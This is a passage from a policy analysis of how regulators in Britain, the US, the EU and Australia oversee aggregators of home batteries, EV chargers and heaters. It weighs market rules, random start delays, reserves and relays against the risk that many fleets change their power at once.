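If the software were high-risk, its provider would have to manage its risks, keep logs and design it so that people could oversee and stop it. Legislators have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The provider would normally check its own compliance, one system at a time, so these checks, like condition 10 of the British licence, would not cover the combined effect of several fleets acting at once.

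### The four answers compared

| Rule | Who must register | At what size | What officials examine | Several fleets together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2222, United States | Aggregators that want to bid | Markets can require no more than 100 kW | Market requirements and local network safety | Possibly, on the same local wires |
| NERC registry | Plant owners, plant operators and network companies | 20 or 75 MVA for plants, 75 MW of demand for networks | Compliance with reliability standards | Not through the registry |
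| Maryland licence | Aggregators | Lighter security rules planned for small firms | Security plans, at the time of licensing | Not yet, though a device registry is planned |
| Ameren's tariff, Illinois | Customers who take the battery rebate | No minimum or maximum total | Equipment, hours and output | Only one programme, in a report due by the end of 2028 |
| Dispatch mode, Australia | Retailers that choose to join | No size compels a fleet to join | Bids and compliance with instructions | Yes, every five minutes, for fleets that join |
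| Cyber security laws, EU | Aggregators above the thresholds | Staff and finances, or the impact of an attack | Security of computer systems | Possibly, in assessments of cyber attacks |
| AI Act, EU | Providers of high-risk systems | No threshold in megawatts | Risk controls and human oversight | No |

### Where permission is missing

The claim that nobody approved the total is weakest for programmes with a named operator. An Illinois battery that discharges at 4 p.m. is doing what a commission approved, and an Australian fleet in dispatch mode will follow instructions based on the whole market. Virginia's target also specifies a size, 450 MW.

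The claim is strongest for devices that follow prices without selling anything. The AEMC considered them as a group and left them outside dispatch, at least for now. No American or European rule described here requires anyone to approve their combined response, though the Illinois tariff may have counterparts in the national laws of EU member states. The claim also has some support where several aggregators operate in the same region, because their regulators mostly examine one firm or programme at a time.

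Much of the remaining approval does not limit how freely an aggregator's software can make decisions. FERC has approved access to markets, and the European cyber security laws deal with intruders. The Illinois schedule is the most specific approval and covers the least autonomous control, because it leaves the software almost no choice about when to act. Software that chooses its own hours in response to a price has the most freedom and generally needs no approval.

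## Whether market rules, device limits and operators keep control bounded

Even when an aggregator's software needs nobody's approval, its contracts, its customers' half-empty batteries and the operator's reserves all limit what it can do. On the opposing view, these limits would stop an aggregator long before it could disturb a grid. But a limit that works on one battery may do little when a hundred thousand batteries reach it together, and a limit on how long power can flow does not help in the first few seconds.

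### What the market charges for

Electricity suppliers buy power in advance, and an imbalance charge settles any difference between what they bought and what their customers used. In Britain, this is calculated for each half hour. Suppose a supplier buys 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) at £70 each, but its customers' batteries charge unexpectedly and raise consumption to 250 MWh. The supplier must buy the other 50 MWh at the imbalance price. If the whole grid is short of power and that price is £130, the supplier pays £3,000 more than it would have with a correct forecast, but if the grid has power to spare and the price is £40, it pays £1,500 less.

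The charge is therefore highest when many suppliers err in the same direction, so it is one of the few market rules that respond to the total. Hirth relies on it in arguing that retailers will learn to anticipate their customers' batteries. But it gives a supplier a reason to do this only if the accounts use customers' actual half-hourly readings. If they assume a typical daily pattern, a battery that charges at midnight barely changes its supplier's costs. More than 11.3 million British smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement by July 2026, according to techUK's *Goverment, NESO, Ofgem publish Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026), and millions more still had to move.

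The accounts also measure energy, not how abruptly it starts to flow. A fleet that draws 500 MW for a whole half-hour uses 250 MWh, as does a fleet that sits idle for fifteen minutes and then draws 1,000 MW for the other fifteen. The supplier pays the same in either case.

A firm doesn't lose money just because others follow the same price. Suppose power costs £60 per MWh more in the evening than after midnight. Ten firms can each shift 50 MWh of charging, and each shift narrows the gap by £5 per MWh. If all ten shift, the gap falls to £10 and each firm saves £500. If one held back, it would save nothing and the other nine would save £750 each. The ten would save more in total if only six shifted (£9,000 instead of £5,000), but no firm has a reason to be one of the four that don't. The narrower gap reduces each firm's saving but doesn't stop the shift, so 500 MWh of charging moves to the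 same hours.

Delivery penalties apply to firms that have sold a response. PJM has a strict one: a fast-balancing provider earns nothing for any hour in which its performance score falls below 75%. Almassalkhi and colleagues explain that the score averages three measures: how closely the fleet's power tracks the request, how well its movements correlate with the request, and how late they are. A fleet with perfect marks for correlation and delay could therefore score only 30% for tracking and still pass, with an average of about 77%. The penalty also pushes firms to follow the signal. A fleet that held back because a street's wires were overloaded would lose marks, and if the signal were wrong, the fleets that followed it most closely would still be paid the most.

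Market rules also depend on telemetry, the measurements of what devices are doing. Britain's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* requires that a home charger be able to measure its power every second and send the figure over a network. Each figure must be within 10% of the true value, and the errors must not be systematic. The ban on systematic errors matters far more for a fleet. About 71,000 chargers of 7 kW together draw 500 MW. If each reading is off by 10% in a random direction, the total is off by about 0.2 MW, but if every charger reads 10% low, the total is off by 50 MW.

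These rules require the ability to report but don't oblige anyone to send the readings to NESO. In a system that broadcasts commands, constant reporting from every device is a heavy burden, so aggregators often work from predictions. Almassalkhi and colleagues suggest that an aggregator could infer its fleet's response from measurements at a substation or from grid frequency. This may be reasonable if one virtual power plant has enrolled most of the demand, but if five fleets share the same wires, the substation reading shows only their combined response.

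### How long a device can keep going

A home battery that stores 13.5 kWh and delivers up to 5 kW can run at full power for 2.7 hours. A hundred thousand of them can supply 500 MW for that long before they must recharge. This limit prevents anyone who controls the fleet from using it to coerce a grid's operators for days.

The limit on stored energy does not change the size of the first step, which is 500 MW whether the batteries are full or nearly empty. Running a battery at 5 kW for 30 seconds, the time in which Europe's containment reserves typically act, takes about 0.04 kWh, or 0.3% of its capacity. The reserves will therefore have either contained the disturbance or failed to do so before stored energy becomes a constraint.

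Running out of storage capacity can also cause a second disturbance. In *A Model-Predictive Control Method for Coordinating Virtual Power Plants and Packetized Resources*, Amini, Khurram and colleagues (2019) simulated a grid based on Vermont's, with 609 MW of demand, and suddenly removed 50 MW of it. A half-full 45 MWh battery absorbed 45 MW of the surplus, and a virtual power plant of emulated devices absorbed the rest. After about 36 minutes, the battery filled up and stopped, so a conventional generator had to cut its output to make up for the lost 45 MW. A controller that tracked stored energy and planned ahead began reducing the battery's charging at about 13 minutes, and the two resources kept contributing for over an hour.

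That result came from one large battery on a simulated grid. Home batteries with different amounts of charge would drop out at different times, which should soften the second step. Identical batteries that had all charged fully during the same hours of cheap electricity would soften it much less.

Comfort limits work like limits on stored energy, because they restrict how long air conditioners can change their demand more than how large the change can be. In the simulation of 1,000 air conditioners by Almassalkhi and colleagues, changing the thermostats by 1 °C instead of 2 °C allowed a similar change in power, but for a much shorter time. The duration also depended on whether demand was lowered or raised. On a 30 °C day, a 2 °C change could hold demand 1.5 MW lower for three hours, or 1.5 MW higher for only two and a half.

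Connection standards govern how the inverters on batteries and solar panels respond when grid voltage or frequency is abnormal. IEEE 1547 is the main American standard, and AS/NZS 4777.2 applies in Australia and New Zealand. Both require inverters to stay connected through brief disturbances and to reduce their output when frequency rises too high. Under AS/NZS 4777.2, batteries must also charge more slowly when frequency falls. Each inverter relies on its own measurements to do this, so the protection still works if the aggregator's servers are down.

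These standards apply to each device separately, but they help manage the combined effect because every inverter on a grid measures nearly the same frequency. For the same reason, a bad setting can do harm on a large scale. Germany once required small solar systems to disconnect at 50.2 Hz, which was harmless when there were few of them. Once there were gigawatts of them, a rise to that frequency could have disconnected far more power than the reserves could replace, even though the inverters were following an approved technical rule. Germany had to retrofit systems already on roofs. Modern standards require a gradual response to frequency instead, but they don't govern when a battery may react to a price.

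### Ten random minutes

To keep devices from starting together, the UK Government requires each charger in Britain, under regulation 11 of the charger rules, to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds whenever charging would start or its rate would change. The delay is chosen to the nearest second. Chargers must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable.

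If chargers that would have added 500 MW at midnight instead spread their starts evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by 50 MW a minute, so only 25 MW has arrived after 30 seconds. With about 71,000 chargers, random variation typically changes the power that starts in a given minute by less than 1 MW. Spreading the starts over 30 minutes would reduce the rise to about 17 MW a minute.

The full 500 MW still arrives by 00:10. A fleet ten times as large would add 500 MW every minute, so the same rule gives less protection as sales grow. But unlike most device limits, the delay works equally well if the chargers belong to forty brands, because spreading every brand over ten minutes also spreads the total.

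The government's rules can also make chargers switch on together. New chargers come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which the rules define as 08:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00. If many owners accept a default that begins when the evening peak ends, their cars could all be set to start charging at 22:00. The random delay is partly meant to manage the effects of rules like this. Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) gives two examples of the danger: a tariff that prompts many chargers to switch at once, and the recovery from a power cut.

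The delay doesn't apply if the user has overridden it, if a smart meter or something else has already applied an equivalent delay, or if the charger is providing "response DSR services". The UK Government defines these as changes to charging that mainly benefit the electricity system and that someone other than the user controls directly by sending signals to the charger. The guidance gives fast frequency response as an example. A charger couldn't provide that service if it waited ten minutes before responding to a sudden shortage.

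The third exception removes the delay where one firm can move the most power at once. An aggregator with 500 MW of chargers under direct control may lawfully change them all within seconds. Britain's planned load control licence covers firms that command devices but not those that only publish prices, whereas the delay applies mostly to chargers that respond to prices and not to those under direct command. The two rules could complement each other, provided that every fleet falls under at least one.

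*The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, published in draft in December 2025, might open a gap between the compulsory delay and the licence. The draft would extend the delay to home batteries and electric heating from 31 December 2027, but its definition of the services exempt from the delay omits the condition that they mainly benefit the electricity system. DESNZ describes the exception simply as a device responding to a load controller's instructions. Those instructions include the cost-saving schedules that the proposed Class C exemption would free from the licence, so a manufacturer could start 700 MW of chargers at midnight with neither a compulsory delay nor a licence condition. A lawyer might argue that a stored schedule isn't "direct" control, but it would be better for the final text to settle the point.

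The draft would also let users cancel the delay for only one charging session at a time. The existing rules let users cancel it, and DESNZ found that some firms had taken this to mean that users could switch it off permanently. If the delay were off on a tenth of the chargers in the example, 50 MW would start at exactly midnight and the rest would follow at 45 MW a minute.

Industry has accepted the delay without much enthusiasm. Energy UK (2024), which represents energy companies, asked for more work on the random offset to reduce the risk of large synchronised changes. BEAMA, a manufacturers' association, wants the delay to apply only where there is a real risk of devices acting together, and opposes it for home heating. Its objection is reasonable for a heat pump that starts because its own house has cooled, since the neighbours' houses will usually cool at other times, but weaker for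 one that starts because a cheap rate has begun.

### Asking permission for each packet

Packetised energy management, the method behind the 2021 test of 223 water heaters, builds randomness into the commands. Each heater requests energy in packets, and each packet is permission to run for a fixed period of 1 to 10 minutes. The heater sends requests more often when its water is colder, but their exact timing is random. The aggregator accepts requests only when it needs more demand. After each packet, the heater switches off and must send a new request to run again. If its water gets too cold, the heater temporarily leaves the scheme and runs without permission.

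No command in this scheme can switch on every idle device. At the test's rate of about 25 requests a minute, the aggregator could have started only about 11% of the fleet each minute, even if it had accepted them all. At the same proportion, a 500 MW fleet could add at most 56 MW a minute, close to the rate under the British random delay. Reductions are also gradual, because heaters already running finish their packets.

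The design was still fast enough for a demanding service. In a test using PJM's data for a balancing signal that changes every 2 to 4 seconds, the fleet scored over 92%. Almassalkhi and colleagues put most thermal power stations at 80 to 90% and large batteries at 95% or better. The fleet's weakest mark was 83%, for how closely it tracked the requested power. So a fleet can be useful even if its devices can't all move at once, which weakens the case for exempting every commanded fleet from a delay.

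Almassalkhi and Hines helped to develop the method, and 223 heaters is a small fleet. The limit on speed can also change. If the aggregator refuses requests for a long time, the water cools and the heaters send requests more often. Eventually they leave the scheme and switch on anyway. Shorter packets also make the fleet faster, but they require more switching and more messages. No law requires aggregators to use this design, and an aggregator that wants the fastest response has a reason to choose broadcasting instead.

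### What an operator can do in time

Reserves are the operator's first defence. They respond to frequency, which reflects the total imbalance between supply and demand, so they work the same way whether a power station or forty brands of charger caused the problem. They don't depend on an aggregator's software unless the aggregator is supplying them. But reserves are limited and can run out. Energy-Storage.news' *UK's latest frequency regulation grid service launched* describes the first test of Dynamic Containment, a British service that pays for fast reserves. Less than 24 hours after the service began, a cable importing 1,000 MW from abroad tripped. The 139 MW of batteries in the scheme responded, and other sources had to cover the remaining 861 MW. By 2022, batteries provided all of that service, according to National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor. The reserves that would contain a disturbance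 from a fleet of home batteries are therefore partly batteries too, with the same limit on stored energy.

Network companies can limit how much power homes export. One way is a dynamic operating envelope, a cap that the company recalculates as conditions change and below which the aggregator can operate freely. Lowering the cap from 5 kW to 1.5 kW at 100,000 homes would cut their maximum export from 500 MW to 150 MW. A cap already in place limits the initial jump in exports, but a new one has to reach the devices before it helps. The company also needs an accurate model of its own wires to calculate the caps, which Almassalkhi and colleagues call an active area of research. In their design, the company and the aggregator exchange the caps over a secure link, so the aggregator's software has to work and handle the caps faithfully. An export cap also doesn't limit the power drawn when batteries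 all start charging.

A local utility may be able to block a dispatch that would threaten its network's safety or reliability, because FERC's Order 2222 requires American market operators to allow for this. The utility first has to know how heavily loaded a particular line is and which devices the dispatch would call on. Someone then has to tell the market operator or the aggregator, which probably takes minutes, and the aggregator's software has to cancel the command. This can work well for a dispatch that the market schedules in advance, but it is too slow for one that has already begun. The utility also can't use it when chargers are following a tariff, because there is no dispatch to block.

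As a last resort, relays disconnect blocks of customers within a fraction of a second if frequency falls too low, using only their own measurements. No aggregator can prevent this, so it is the hardest of these limits to get around. But it helps only if the disconnected customers are together using more power than they export. If 1,000 homes on a line are each exporting 3 kW from their batteries, disconnecting them removes 3 MW of supply and makes the shortage worse. To avoid this, the operator must know which way power is flowing on each line at that moment. More selective methods exist, such as South Australia's requirement that an appointed agent be able to switch off new rooftop solar systems remotely, but they again depend on somebody's software.

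| Limit | What it binds | What it restricts | Does it work without the aggregator's software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance charge | One firm, at a price that reflects the total | Profit from a bad forecast | Yes, afterwards |
| Delivery penalty | One fleet | Failure to deliver what the firm sold | Yes, afterwards |
| Telemetry | One device or fleet | Nothing directly | Often not |
| Power rating | One device | Size of the step | Yes |
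| Stored energy and comfort | One device | Duration | Yes |
| Connection standards | One device, but all respond to the same frequency | Behaviour during a disturbance | Yes |
| Random delay | One device, and it also spreads the total | Speed, except under direct commands | Yes |
| Packetised energy management | One fleet | Speed | No |
| Reserves | The total, up to the size of the reserves | Change in frequency | Yes, unless the aggregator supplies them |
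| Export caps | One home | Size of exports | Not in the shared-link design |
| Blocked dispatch | One fleet | A dispatch that hasn't started | No |
| Emergency disconnection | The total | Spread of a failure | Yes |

### Why the layers might be enough

Operators' and aggregators' best argument is that a dangerous event has to get past every safeguard in the table, so no single one has to be sufficient. Suppose chargers are due to add 500 MW at midnight. Suppliers have a financial reason to forecast this demand and buy the energy in advance. Their buying keeps the midnight price from falling as far, which moves some of the charging to other hours. The random delay spreads out the rest, so demand rises by 50 MW a minute. European control centres read the error every 4 to 10 seconds, so at most about 8 MW arrives between readings, an ordinary amount for automatic reserves to correct.

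Reserves cover forecast errors, and an aggregator can correct its own mistake by sending another command. Even with no delay, a 500 MW step is less than a third of the loss that Britain survived in March 2025. The batteries will run out in a few hours whatever anyone does, and relays provide backup if the other safeguards fail.

This argument is strong for devices that follow a price, at least in Britain and at today's fleet sizes. It doesn't depend on anyone commanding the devices or even knowing who made them. But it depends mostly on the random delay, which covers only private chargers sold since 30 June 2022, excluding rapid ones. A country without such a rule has to rely much more on its forecasts and reserves.

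The argument from layers also depends on the layers failing for separate reasons. Suppose each of three layers fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a shared fault disables all three one time in a thousand, the risk is about a thousand times higher, and testing each layer separately would hardly reveal the difference.

### When they fail together

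The first such condition is several fleets obeying direct commands at the moment the price changes. Suppose four aggregators each have 500 MW of home batteries discharging into an expensive half-hour that ends at 19:00. All four stop at 19:00, and the grid loses 2,000 MW within seconds, more than Britain lost in March 2025. No battery has exceeded its rating, and every firm has delivered what it sold. Britain's delay doesn't yet cover batteries, and the draft would exempt these commands, so only the reserves and the relays are left to respond. Each aggregator sees only its own 500 MW, so none has an obvious reason to reduce its output gradually.

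A failure of shared software could remove several protections at once. Export caps and instructions to block dispatches may both pass through the aggregator's platform, as may the readings that would reveal a problem. The draft British rules would let a load controller remotely adjust the length of the random delay to manage its fleet better. DESNZ intends licence conditions to stop firms from using this ability in a way that endangers the grid, but those conditions wouldn't deter an intruder who had taken over the platform.

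Chargers must still be able to charge when they lose their network connection, so that drivers aren't stranded. The guidance says the rules don't otherwise specify how a disconnected charger should behave. If a platform fails while 71,000 cars are waiting for its command to start, some charger models might keep waiting and others might begin charging. If the chargers treat the failure as an ordinary start, their random delays should spread out the starts, but an operator can't plan for the result without knowing how each model behaves.

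Recovery from a power cut is harder still. Houses have cooled, hot-water tanks need heating and cars haven't charged, so devices that normally run at different times all draw power at once. Random delays of up to ten minutes would spread out the restart, but most of the heaters would still be running at the end of that time. A British working group of officials, NESO and local network companies has raised this risk with DESNZ, and a similar one after a communications failure. In December 2025 DESNZ proposed non-binding recommendations on how devices should behave, and said it intended to make them mandatory in regulations planned for 2027.

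Most of this calls for limits on how fast devices can change their power, including when they are following commands. If every fleet could change by no more than 10% of its capacity a minute, the four fleets in the example would take ten minutes to stop, and no aggregator would need to know what the others were doing. But operators would lose the fast response they now buy from batteries. Exempting only devices that are responding to frequency or to the system operator's own instruction would keep that response and still slow down fleets that are responding to prices.
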